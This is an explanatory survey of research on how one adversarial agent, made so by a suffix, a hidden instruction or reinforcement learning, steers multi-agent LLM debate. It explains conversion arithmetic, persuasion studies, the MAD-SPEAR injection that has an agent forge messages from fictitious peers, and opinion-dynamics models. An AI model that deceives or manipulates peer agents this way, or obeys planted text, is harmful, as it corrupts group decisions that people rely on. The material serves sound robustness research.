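# How a single adversarially optimised agent can steer the consensus of an LLM multi-agent system

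## What does it mean for one agent to steer a group of language models?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling step picks one token and appends it, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The input, called the prompt, usually contains standing instructions (the system prompt), a question and some earlier messages, which the model receives as one sequence of tokens.

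An agent is a language model with its own instructions that reads other agents' messages and replies to them. Designers connect several agents in the hope that the group will answer better than any member would alone. In multi-agent debate, a common arrangement, the agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds before a final decision. An attacker steers such a group through one agent by controlling what that agent reads, its instructions or how its model was trained, and using that control to decide what the group concludes.

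### How a debate runs

Most experiments on the subject build on the protocol in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li et al., 2024). Each agent first answers the question alone. The software then copies the other agents' replies, including their reasoning, into each agent's next prompt, with an instruction to use them as advice and update its answer. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds. If the agents still disagree, the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

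One of their examples has three agents and two rounds. Six positive integers sit on the faces of a cube, each corner carries the product of the three faces that meet there, and the corner products sum to 1001. What do the six face numbers add up to? The options are 18, 13, 1001 and 31. In the first round agent 1 chose 18, agent 2 chose 1001 and agent 3 chose 31. In the second round all three chose 31, which is right. (The corner products sum to (a+b)(c+d)(e+f), where each bracket pairs two opposite faces. The only way to write 1001 as three factors above one is 7 × 11 × 13, and those add up to 31.)

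A vote after the first round would have ended in a three-way tie, but when the agents exchanged messages, the one with the right answer persuaded the other two. Such corrections seem to happen often enough to raise accuracy. With three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds, Du and colleagues measured 67.0% accuracy on arithmetic for a single agent, 75.0% for a majority vote without discussion and 81.8% for debate.

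However, nothing in the protocol checks that the agent who persuades the others is right. When the agents were unsure of a fact, such as a computer scientist's birthplace, debate always brought them to one shared answer, which Du and colleagues describe as "not necessarily correct". They also found their agents "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback, and could lengthen the debates by rewording the request so that each agent gave more weight to its own answer. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) point out in *When collaboration fails* that the benefits of debate depend on every participant acting honestly.

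### From replies to a verdict

How much one dishonest member can do depends on the decision rule. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires unanimity in groups of two, so the attack succeeds only if both agents end on the attacker's answer. For larger groups, it uses a majority vote that includes the manipulated agent. A bigger model, Llama3-70B, reads the final replies and reports what the group concluded, and the researchers spot-check its reports. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a majority vote of only the honest agents, those trying to reach the right answer.

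In a majority vote among N agents, where N is odd and one agent is adversarial, a majority is (N+1)/2 votes. The adversarial agent casts one of these, so if all the honest agents start with the correct answer, it needs (N−1)/2 conversions. A conversion is an honest agent's switch from a correct answer to a wrong one during the debate. The adversary needs one conversion in a group of three and fifty in a group of 101. This is always exactly half of the honest agents, so the number of agents it has to convert grows with the group.

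| Group, including one adversarial agent | Decision rule | Conversions needed for the attacker's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 agents | unanimity | 1 |
| 3 agents | majority of all members | 1 |
| 4 agents | majority of the 3 honest members | 2 |
| 5 agents | majority of all members | 2 |
| 101 agents | majority of all members | 50 |

The row with four agents is the debate set-up of Ju and colleagues, which leaves out the adversary's vote. If all four agents voted, the attacker's answer would need three votes, which would still require two conversions. But a single conversion would then produce a 2–2 tie and deny the right answer a majority. Without the adversary's vote, a single conversion leaves the right answer with a 2–1 majority. However, one of the three honest agents is instructed to adopt the answers that others argue for, so it should be easier to convert than the other two.

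When a group of N agents must agree unanimously, an adversary can block agreement just by holding out, but to install a wrong answer it has to convert all N−1 honest agents. Ju and colleagues remove this veto in their second experiment, a game where agents try to gather at the same number on a line. The game ends in success as soon as all the honest agents are at the same number, wherever the adversary is.

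All these counts are upper limits in practice, because honest agents make mistakes, and one that already prefers the attacker's answer doesn't need converting. In Ju and colleagues' experiments, honest agents answered only 68.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with no adversary present.

### How a member becomes adversarial

The attacker may tamper with the input. An adversarial suffix is a short string of tokens, found by search, that pushes a model toward a chosen output when added to the end of a prompt. M-Spoiler, a method from Liu and colleagues, searches for such a suffix on one model, the target agent, and simulates a debate during the search so that the effect lasts beyond the first reply. The attack changes the question the target agent receives but not its weights or instructions.

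The other agents also need the question, so it is hard to tell which agents read the suffix attached to it. Liu and colleagues draw the suffixed prompt as the input to the whole pair, but they don't explicitly say that the second agent reads the suffix. They also searched for suffixes on the model Qwen2 and then tested them on a pair of other models, Llama3 and Vicuna, an experiment that makes sense only if non-target agents read the suffix.

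The attacker can also write the member's instructions. In *When Allies Turn Foes*, Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025) told agents to give counterfactual answers, and Kraidia and colleagues put an instructed adversary into a debate. The other agents don't see these instructions. They read only the adversarial agent's arguments and answers, which look like any other contribution.

The attacker can also train the member. Ju and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a small model's policy, the rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. They adjust the model's weights until its arguments reliably persuade honest agents. They call the trained model an insider because it joins the group as an ordinary member and acts only through its messages and declared answers. The insider also has a private prompt that names the wrong option it must defend, so this method combines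 a hidden instruction with training. The other agents can't see this prompt or any trace of the training.

In one of their debates, the agents had to sum the list 1, 2, 3, 4 in Python. All three honest agents answered 10 in the first round. The insider wrote out the addition correctly but gave the total as 12 and announced a final consensus on 12. In the second round, one honest agent endorsed the insider's calculation and switched to 12. If another had switched, 12 would have won the vote.

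### What the attacker knows

For a suffix attack, knowing an agent means having its weights, so that the attacker can compute how a change of token in the suffix would change the probability of the wanted reply. Liu and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- No agent: the attacker optimises the suffix on some other model and hopes that it carries over (a black-box attack).
- One agent: the attacker has the target agent's weights and knows nothing of its peers (grey-box). This is their main case.
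- All agents: the attacker can rehearse the debate with the real members (white-box).

Liu and colleagues tested M-Spoiler on different groups at different levels of knowledge, so their success rates need careful comparison. They report rates of 4.16% and 6.25% with no agent known, and of 96.52% and 57.63% with one agent known. The no-agent tests paired Llama3 with Vicuna and with another model, Guanaco. Both partners were also hard to sway when they debated the known agent Qwen2, where the attack succeeded in only 7.63% and 15.27% of trials. With the partner held fixed, knowing one agent therefore raised the rate from about 4% to 8% for Vicuna and from about 6% to 15% for Guanaco. One pair, Qwen2 with Llama2, allows a comparison between knowing one agent and knowing both. The rate rose from 57.63% to 62.24%, but the standard deviations across random seeds were 5.46 and 4.05 points, so that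 gain may be noise.

The trained insider doesn't fit on this ladder. Ju and colleagues give it the layout of the group and the honest agents' system prompts, but no access to their weights. It learns how each member tends to behave from logged transcripts and a limited number of live interactions. An adversary that works from a hidden instruction alone needs even less, because it can read the debate and respond.

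### What counts as success

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong outcome will do. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the group reaches an outcome the attacker wanted. Ju and colleagues mostly report the share of honest agents whose final answer is correct instead, so in their results a lower number means a stronger attack.

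Targeted and untargeted success rates can differ even when there is only one wrong answer. In the main task of Liu and colleagues, the agents judge whether a request is harmful or safe. All the requests are harmful, so "safe" is both the only wrong answer and the attacker's target. Yet for the pair of Qwen2 and Llama2, the targeted rate was 57.63% and the untargeted rate was 95.13%. The difference most likely consists of trials in which the two agents never agreed. Such a trial counts as an untargeted success, since the pair didn't return the correct verdict, but not as a targeted one, since the pair didn't agree on "safe". Reading the higher figure as the share of groups that called a harmful request safe would overstate that share by 37.5 percentage points.

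A success rate also means little without knowing how often the same group gives the attacker's answer when there is no attack. On the harmfulness task, Qwen2 and Llama3 never gave the attacker's answer without an attack. On a textual entailment task (judging whether one sentence follows from another), Liu and colleagues found that the same pair gave the attacker's answer in 75.83% of trials with no suffix.

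### Three causes of a wrong verdict

A group of three agents, one of them adversarial, can return a wrong answer in three ways. An honest agent may start with the right answer and abandon it after reading the adversary's message. The adversary's vote may also decide the result without any agent changing its answer. If one honest agent is right and the other has made its own mistake, the adversary can vote with the mistaken agent, and the wrong answer wins two to one. Finally, if the manipulated text is in a question that every agent reads, a suffix that misleads the target agent may also mislead its peers, whose first replies can then be wrong before they receive any messages.

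Only conversion, in which one agent's contributions change what the others conclude, is steering in the full sense. An extra vote affects only the tally and matters less as the group grows. A text that misleads several models at once would do so without any interaction between them, and debate might even correct some of the resulting errors.

The experiments differ in how well they separate the causes. In the debates of Ju and colleagues, the adversary's vote doesn't count and its text reaches the others only as messages, so any fall in accuracy relative to the no-attack runs must come from those messages. The causes are harder to separate in suffix attacks. Liu and colleagues show a debate in which the second agent first calls a request for identity-theft instructions harmful, then calls it safe after reading the target agent's replies. The suffix may have contributed directly to this conversion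 if it was also in the second agent's prompt. One could test this by adding the suffix only to the target agent's copy of the question.

In their largest group, Liu and colleagues put one Qwen2 agent, the target, among 100 copies of Llama3, and the M-Spoiler suffix produced a wrong majority in 9.41% of trials. Each agent in that experiment reads a reply picked at random from its peers. If each reads one reply per round, the target agent's message reaches about one other agent per round. Even if every agent that read a wrong answer adopted it at once, the number of wrong answers would only about double each round at first, and a majority of 51 would take roughly seven rounds. M-Spoiler optimises its suffix on simulated debates of two rounds. Unless the test debates ran far longer than that, one agent's persuasion can't have produced those wrong majorities, and the suffix much more likely misled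 the copies of Llama3 directly.

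## Why do honest agents adopt one adversary's wrong answer?

In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker only instructs one agent to argue for a wrong answer, without searching for a suffix or training a model. From the second round on, every honest agent reads the adversary's message along with a request to reconsider. If an honest agent switches, it writes its own explanation for the wrong answer, which the others read in the next round. The adversary never switches, and models of opinion change predict that this alone gives it a lot of influence.

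An honest agent could move toward the adversary because of the argument, its confident tone or the number of agents that seem to agree with it. Asking the agent to reconsider also has its own effect.

### Accuracy falls from round to round

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran this attack in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, using groups of three copies of one model, one of which was the adversary. The debates lasted three rounds, and after each round the researchers reminded the adversary to keep its answer. They tested five models on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets: MMLU (57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and Scalr (US Supreme Court cases). They repeated the evaluation five times.

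These are the results on TruthfulQA. Agreement is the average share of the two honest agents that give the same answer as the adversary.

| Model | Honest agents' accuracy, rounds 1 to 3 | Agreement with the adversary, rounds 1 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% → 41.4% → 28.3% | 22.7% → 36.7% → 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.5% → 40.5% → 33.5% | 18.8% → 37.8% → 51.7% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 55.2% → 47.6% → 39.3% | 23.5% → 23.9% → 42.9% |
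| Qwen 1.5 14B | 48.2% → 43.9% → 38.5% | 24.6% → 34.7% → 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% → 67.4% → 65.3% | 33.6% → 21.3% → 23.2% |

Llama 3 did worst on the medical questions, where its honest agents' accuracy fell from 43.1% to 15.9% and agreement with the adversary reached 72.9%. When Amayuelas and colleagues extended debates between GPT-3.5-era models to nine rounds, agents that had switched to a wrong answer kept it. Groups of up to six agents started with higher accuracy but still became less accurate with each round. Kraidia and colleagues report similar results with their own instructed adversary. It lowered accuracy by 10–40% and increased consensus on wrong answers by over 30%, and adding agents or rounds did not reliably protect against it.

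GPT-4o is the exception. The accuracy of its majority vote rose during the debate on two of the four question sets, by 2.6 points on TruthfulQA and 8.8 on Scalr, and fell by about six points on the other two. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o is hard to persuade or its adversary was weak, because the adversary in those groups was also GPT-4o and often gave the right answer when its instructions named a wrong one. On MMLU it did so on 33% of the questions in the first round and 16% in the last, compared with about 7% for the Llama 3 adversary.

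### What replacing an honest member costs

When an adversary replaces an honest member, the group loses that member's vote and any help it would have given, even if the adversary persuades no one.

Amayuelas and colleagues calculate how much an adversary lowers the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose each honest agent is right with probability p, independently of the others. Three honest agents then produce a correct majority with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 89.6% when p is 0.8. If one of the three is always wrong, both of the others have to be right, and the probability drops to p², or 64%. The adversary's vote lowers accuracy by 25.6 points before the agents read each other's messages. In practice the loss is often smaller, because copies of one model tend to be right on the same questions. GPT-3.5 has 55.5% accuracy on TruthfulQA, so two independent copies would outvote an adversary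 on only 31% of questions, but the actual figure in the first round was 47.2%.

The effect of the lost help is harder to calculate, but Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured it directly in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. They started with three copies of one model, then replaced one copy with a different model, which was honest in some panels and adversarial in others. The adversary's prompt told it to commit to a plausible wrong answer, give a brief rationale and skip any checking. Debates ran for five rounds. The table gives the final accuracy of the honest agents, excluding the replacement model.

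| Honest agents and questions | No outsider | Honest outsider | Adversarial outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard competition mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard competition mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, grade-school arithmetic | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

The outsider was gpt-oss-120b in the first two rows and Gemma 2B in the third. Within each row, the honest agents in all three panels were about equally accurate before the debates, so the gaps come from what they read.

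Llama-3.1-70B loses 49.3 points when the outsider is adversarial instead of honest. Of these, 29.3 are the gain an honest outsider would have brought, and the other 20 are a drop below the panel with no outsider. GPT-4.1 loses 6.9 points, nearly all of them the missed gain, and the adversary leaves it only 0.3 points below the panel of three GPT-4.1 agents. For the small Llama model, most of the loss is a drop below the panel with no outsider.

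Nilayam and colleagues put much less weight on the damage. Their main measure is the share of changed answers that end up wrong, which for Llama-3.1-70B was 89.1% with no outsider and 90.0% with the adversary. From this they calculate that adding an outsider helps unless the probability that it is adversarial exceeds 98.4%. But the measure ignores how often agents change their answers, and they did so far more often with the adversary present. As a share of all first revisions, including those that left the answer unchanged, changes to a wrong answer rose from 11.0% to 39.8%. Based on final accuracy, the break-even probability is (71.1 − 41.8)/(71.1 − 21.8), or about 59%. For the small Llama model it is about 34%, compared with the 76.5% they report.

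In another experiment, one of three identical agents was made adversarial, so the attacker was no more capable than its peers. With GPT-4.1, the total number of right answers didn't change, because the adversary's presence turned 78 right answers wrong and 78 wrong answers right. In some debates the adversary kept the agents from correcting a wrong answer, while in others it seems to have kept them from abandoning a right one. Llama-3.1-70B was less robust. Among questions that all the honest agents first got right, the share on which at least one of them finished wrong rose from 13.6% to 30.8%. Replacing one of the two honest Llama agents with an honest gpt-oss-120b lowered that share to 6.1%, but part of the improvement comes from counting gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model that keeps its own answers, among the honest agents.

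### The request to reconsider

Agents sometimes change their answers even without seeing their peers' replies. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions and kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. When they asked each copy to reflect and answer again, without showing it any other reply, it changed its answer in 37% of cases. The rate also varied with the prompt's wording. On a set of graduate-level science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when simply told to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider.

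An attacker is therefore trying to change answers that the protocol has already made unstable. But the agents' unprompted changes raised accuracy on the disputed questions from 36.9% to 42.2%, so instability alone is unlikely to explain the steady declines that Amayuelas and colleagues found.

An agent may keep its original answer mostly because it can see that answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors unanimously gave a wrong answer to see whether the real subject would follow. An agent first completed statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is...", and Ni and Zou kept only the statements it completed correctly. Scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, and the agent completed the statement again. With three such peers, the model Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of the statements.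 When Ni and Zou replaced its earlier answer with a note saying that it had submitted one, it gave in on 89%.

A protocol that asks for agreement adds to the pressure on honest agents to adopt a wrong answer. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) paired models of different ability, neither of them adversarial, to look for errors in other models' work. In debates that sought consensus, the stronger agent gave up correct judgments to agree with the weaker one, and the pair's performance ended up close to the average of the two.

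### The argument

To find out how much the argument matters, Hao and colleagues held the wrong answer fixed and varied what came with it. A single peer gave either the bare answer, the answer with a claim that it was correct, the answer with generic text that didn't solve anything, or the answer with a plausible but false solution to that particular question. This is how often three models adopted the wrong answer:

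| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and false solution | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A false solution was the most effective message for all three models. The effect of generic text varied. Compared with a mere claim that the answer was correct, it made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. GPT-4o may respond to anything that looks like reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash may discount arguments that lack substance. The false solutions were about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, so length may explain part of the gap between them.

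The levels in this table are too high to apply to ordinary debates. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had already looked susceptible, and they told each agent that its earlier answer was correct, which was true in only 253 of the 500 cases. An agent gives up the right answer easily if it had not chosen that answer itself. This probably explains much of the difference from Amayuelas and colleagues' GPT-4o groups, whose answers hardly changed.

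In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, where the messages came from real peers, 487 agents kept their answer after reflecting on it and after seeing a list of the others' answers, and switched only when they saw the others' reasoning. Of these switches, 166 went from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right. Reasoning clearly persuades some agents that bare answers don't, but in these cases it didn't make them more accurate overall.

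In another test, Ni and Zou kept the number of scripted peers at three and changed what they said. To get from the Sagrada Familia to Madrid, for example, a model has to work out that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain. When the peers said only "Rome", Llama-3.1-8B adopted the wrong answer on 90% of questions. When they also supplied a false intermediate fact (the Sagrada Familia is in Italy), the rate rose to 97%. When they named the right country but a wrong capital for it, the rate fell to 8%. For Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, the three rates were 25%, 52% and 24%. So a wrong answer spreads best with a wrong premise that supports it, and an error that contradicts a fact the model recalls directly can fail even when three peers repeat it.

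Amayuelas and colleagues tried to strengthen the adversary's argument without training, using best-of-N selection. The adversary writes several arguments, and a second model compares each with a one-line defence of the right answer. The adversary then sends the argument that this judge prefers with the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, selection deepened the fall in GPT-3.5's majority accuracy from 25.6 to 32.4 points and turned GPT-4o's 2.6-point gain into a 5-point loss. But with selection, GPT-3.5's agreement with the adversary rose by 30 points, compared with 40 without it. Perhaps the selected arguments dislodged right answers without always installing the adversary's. Giving the adversary background documents on the question helped it slightly with GPT-4o and not at all with GPT-3.5. Kraidia and colleagues found that both methods strengthened their adversary, even when the retrieved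 documents were poor, and they attribute this to the added credibility.

One experiment seems to contradict this, but the attack it tested had almost no effect. Nilayam and colleagues varied the adversary's message to two GPT-4.1 agents from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, testing each version on 100 mathematics problems. The group lost 7.5% of its initially right answers with the bare answer, 5.4% with a confident assertion, 5.8% with a brief rationale and 10.0% with the derivation. They conclude that the effect comes from the presence of a committed wrong peer, not the quality of its argument. However, GPT-4.1 lost 8.7% of such answers with no adversary, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a better argument makes an attack more effective.

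### The tone

The evidence that a confident tone matters by itself is weak. The first two rows of Hao and colleagues' table differ only in the claim that the answer is correct. That claim added 14.4 points for Qwen3-Plus, but only 3.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.4 for GPT-4o. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) showed agents each other's confidence scores while they solved logic puzzles together, and found no significant effect on final accuracy.

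The effect of confidence is hard to isolate because it usually comes with other things that could persuade an agent. When Chen and colleagues had two agents defend opposite answers in front of a judge, the debaters misled the judge with both overconfident claims and fabricated evidence, and the design doesn't separate their effects. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, the model Grok-4.20 revised its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as its reason for changing its own verdict. Grok was among the least accurate of the three models. This is decent evidence that an agent can influence others without being right, but Grok's firmness, wording and arguments all varied together, and Qwen-VL followed the much less stubborn GPT-4.1 far more often, 882 times.

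### The number of peers

Agents also follow peers' answers that come without reasoning. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, 29.3% of the agents that had kept their answer through self-reflection switched to a peer's after seeing only what the others had chosen. The researchers then constructed four peer answers and varied how many were correct. GPT-4o answered correctly in 5.6% of cases when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

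This mostly works against a lone adversary. It normally starts in the situation the last figure describes, as one wrong peer among several right ones, where GPT-4o nearly always stayed with the right answer. Ni and Zou found similar results when a single scripted peer offered only an answer, which swayed 0–10% of agents. The adversary benefits from numbers when the honest agents are already split, or once it has converted one of them. In a group of three, one convert leaves the remaining honest agent facing two peers who agree on the wrong answer.

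Once most agents hold a wrong answer, they rarely recover. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer over 97% of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Part of this gap must reflect difficulty, since wrong majorities form mainly on hard puzzles. Still, Amayuelas and colleagues similarly found that their agents didn't recover from a wrong answer even after nine rounds.

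Models differ in how often they give in to a unanimous group, and model size doesn't predict the rate. In Ni and Zou's tests, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to three peers on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, the much larger Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. Adding peers doesn't always raise the rate either. Gemma gave in to five peers on only 8% of questions, down from 25% with three.

### One agent that imitates several

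If apparent agreement is so powerful, an attacker who controls one agent could try to fake it. *MAD-SPEAR* (Cui and Du, 2025) uses this idea in an attack that resembles the Sybil attack on computer networks, in which one malicious participant creates many false identities. The attacker plants text in outside material that one agent reads, such as a web page. The text makes this agent ignore its peers and write a wrong solution several times, each time under the label that the debate software normally puts before another agent's message. The honest agents then receive one message that looks like several and that credits the fictitious agents with high confidence and special standing.

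Cui and Du tested groups of four that mixed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with moonshot-v1-32k, a conventional model. They compromised a DeepSeek-R1 agent and had it imitate two others. The group solved two sets of arithmetic word problems perfectly without an attack, but failed on 56.7% of them under this one. A simpler attack, which told the compromised agent to ignore its instructions and repeat its last action, caused failures on 6.7%. On questions about logical fallacies, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 46.7%. Compromising one agent in six instead of one in four did not weaken the attack, and a fourth round of debate made the result worse.

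Head count can explain only part of these large effects. By Cui and Du's own count, three honest agents faced one compromised agent and two fictitious ones, which is a tie rather than a wrong majority. They attribute the undiminished effect in the group of six to the text that vouches for the fictitious agents. That text appeals to confidence and authority, and the message also contains a full false solution. The attack also deprived the group of honest help from its best member, DeepSeek-R1. That loss could account for a good part of the decline, since without any attack four moonshot-v1-32k agents averaged about 60% on the arithmetic problems, against 93.3% for the mixed group. The samples were probably small, since the accuracies for the mixed groups are multiples of one fifteenth.

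A group of only Qwen1.5-32B agents avoids the problem of the lost expert. In that group, the attack lowered accuracy on the logical fallacies from 94% to 78%, which is perhaps the best estimate of the forged message's effect. Isolating the effect of the head count would require sending the same false solution under one label and then under several, without the claims of authority.

Cui and Du also found that honest agents built on reasoning models tended to trust their first answer and checked it repeatedly when the others disagreed, while those built on conventional models were quicker to follow the others. The repeated checking led the groups to produce about three times as many tokens under attack.

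### Converted agents can still represent the right premise

An agent that changes its answer may have found the argument convincing, or it may only be producing the answer that fits the conversation. Ni and Zou examined the models' internal activations to tell these apart. They chose questions that depend on an intermediate fact no message in the transcript mentions, such as Spain in the Sagrada Familia example. If the activations still encode "Spain" when the model begins to answer "Rome", the peers haven't replaced the premise of its original answer.

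They read the activations with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an intermediate layer inclines the model to produce later. They measured how often the original premise ranked among the top 100 words in the vocabulary and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control word. Among agents that had given in to three peers, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and a negligible 0.03 for Llama.

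The models were evidently computing the right premise from the question while they stated the majority's answer. They could also have read the premise back from their own earlier answer, which was still in the prompt, but when Ni and Zou hid that answer, the difference was 0.43 for Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the other three models, including Llama.

This doesn't show that the agents privately disagreed. A model might compute "Spain" for any question about the Sagrada Familia without relying on it much, and the same agents' activations also encoded the premise behind the peers' answer. Ni and Zou tried to determine whether the premise still affected the answer by strengthening its trace in the activations. This brought the original answer back in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, although the premise was about as easy to read from Gemma's activations.

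## What does the theory of opinion change predict about an agent that never yields?

An instructed adversary repeats its answer for the whole debate, while the honest agents reconsider theirs every round. Statisticians and sociologists had already studied this asymmetry in human groups. They represented each person's opinion as a number and updated it in each round of discussion to a weighted average of the group's opinions. For a debate between agents, their equations show how far one unyielding agent can move the others and how many rounds it needs.

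### Repeated averaging

The simplest model comes from the psychologist John French and the statistician Morris DeGroot. DeGroot imagined a panel of experts who each assign probabilities to the outcomes of an experiment and want to agree on one set of probabilities. In every round, each expert replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the whole panel's opinions:

zᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(t)

Here zᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion after t rounds of revision. For a debate under attack, let it be the probability that agent i gives to the attacker's answer, from 0 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance). wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j's opinion. Each agent's weights, including the one it gives itself, add up to one.

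When agents update their opinions by repeated averaging, an agent that gives itself all the weight never changes its opinion. In *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) explain that if a group has exactly one such agent, and its influence reaches everyone directly or through others, the whole group ends up with its opinion. In one of their examples, four agents start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1 on an arbitrary scale. The agent at 0.6 never moves, and the other three converge to 0.6, although the initial average was 0.1.

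### Attachment to the first opinion

Real groups often fail to agree, so the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added a term for each person's attachment to their initial opinion:

zᵢ(t+1) = θᵢsᵢ + (1 − θᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(t)

Here sᵢ is the opinion agent i held before the discussion. The agent's stubbornness θᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives that opinion in every round. At θᵢ = 0 the agent follows DeGroot's rule, and at θᵢ = 1 it never changes its opinion.

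The pull toward the initial opinion doesn't fade, so disagreement can last forever. If the three movable agents in the example above have stubbornness 0.22, 0.215 and 0.286, they settle at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67 instead of all converging to 0.6.

### One adversary among honest agents

Suppose all the honest agents start at 0 and have the same stubbornness θ, while the adversary stays at 1. Each honest agent gives weight w to the adversary and 1 − w to the average opinion of the honest agents, itself included. The honest agents then always share one opinion x, which changes as follows:

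x(t+1) = (1 − θ)[w + (1 − w)x(t)]

The term θs has dropped out because s is 0. To find where the opinion settles, set x(t+1) and x(t) to the same value x\* and solve:

x\* = (1 − θ)w / (θ + (1 − θ)w)

The numerator is the adversary's pull, and the denominator is that pull plus the pull of the initial opinion. If θ is 0, x\* is 1 for any positive w, so even an adversary that gets 1% of the attention wins eventually. If θ is greater than 0, x\* exceeds one half only if w is greater than θ/(1 − θ). That threshold is 0.25 for θ = 0.2 and 1 for θ = 0.5, so agents with θ of 0.5 or more never come to favour the adversary's answer, however much attention they give the adversary.

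For groups with unequal weights, *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the general solution z(∞) = (I − (I − Θ)W)⁻¹Θz(0), where W is the table of weights, Θ has the agents' stubbornness on its diagonal and I is the identity matrix.

| Stubbornness θ | Weight on adversary w | Honest opinion after 1, 2 and 3 revisions | Limit | First revision above one half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.438, 0.578 | 1 | 3rd |
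| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 | 1 | 7th |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.225, 0.377, 0.479 | 0.69 | 4th |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 | 0.5 | never |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08, 0.138, 0.179 | 0.29 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125, 0.172, 0.189 | 0.2 | never |

### Short debates can end before the adversary has won

Each revision multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by (1 − θ)(1 − w), which is 0.675 in the third row of the table. In that row, the honest agents will eventually favour the attacker's answer, but after two revisions their opinion is only 0.377. A three-round debate allows just two revisions, because the agents answer alone in the first round, so it would end with the right answer and the attack would appear to have failed.

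So a low success rate in a short debate can mean that the agents resist the adversary or that it ran out of time. Running the same debate for longer would show which. In the fifth row, extra rounds would barely help the adversary, because the limit is 0.29.

Group size also affects how long the adversary needs to win. If each honest agent divides its attention equally among all N members, w is 1/N. With θ = 0, an adversary in a group of 101 still wins, but only after 70 revisions. With θ = 0.2, it can't win in a group of that size, because the limit is 0.04, compared with 0.57 in a group of three and 0.44 in a group of five.

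### Fitting the equations to language models

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested whether debates between language models follow these equations. Earlier studies had mostly compared the answers before and after the debate, but Abedini said her team wanted to know "what happens in between" (idw, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem*, 2026).

Groups of four, six or eight agents answered 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request, each with five options. One agent in each group was instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong option as its own view. The agents first answered alone and then revised their answers for ten rounds. In every round, each agent reported a probability for each option, and the equations used these probabilities as the agents' opinions. The six models were Gemini 3 Flash,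 GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Ministral-3-14B.

Their version of the equation has a third term, for the opinion an agent held in the previous round. They chose the parameters that best reproduced the reported probabilities and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that the equations account for. R² ranged from 0.851 for Ministral to 0.982 for Gemini. When they fitted the equations to the rounds up to the seventh and predicted rounds 8 to 10, R² was between 0.766 and 0.968.

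They then compared three networks of six agents. In a complete network, every agent reads all the others. In a star, one agent at the hub exchanges messages with all the others, which can't read each other. An adversary at the hub is the only peer that the honest agents hear, so w is 1 and the limit is 1 − θ. An adversary at the edge has to convince the hub first.

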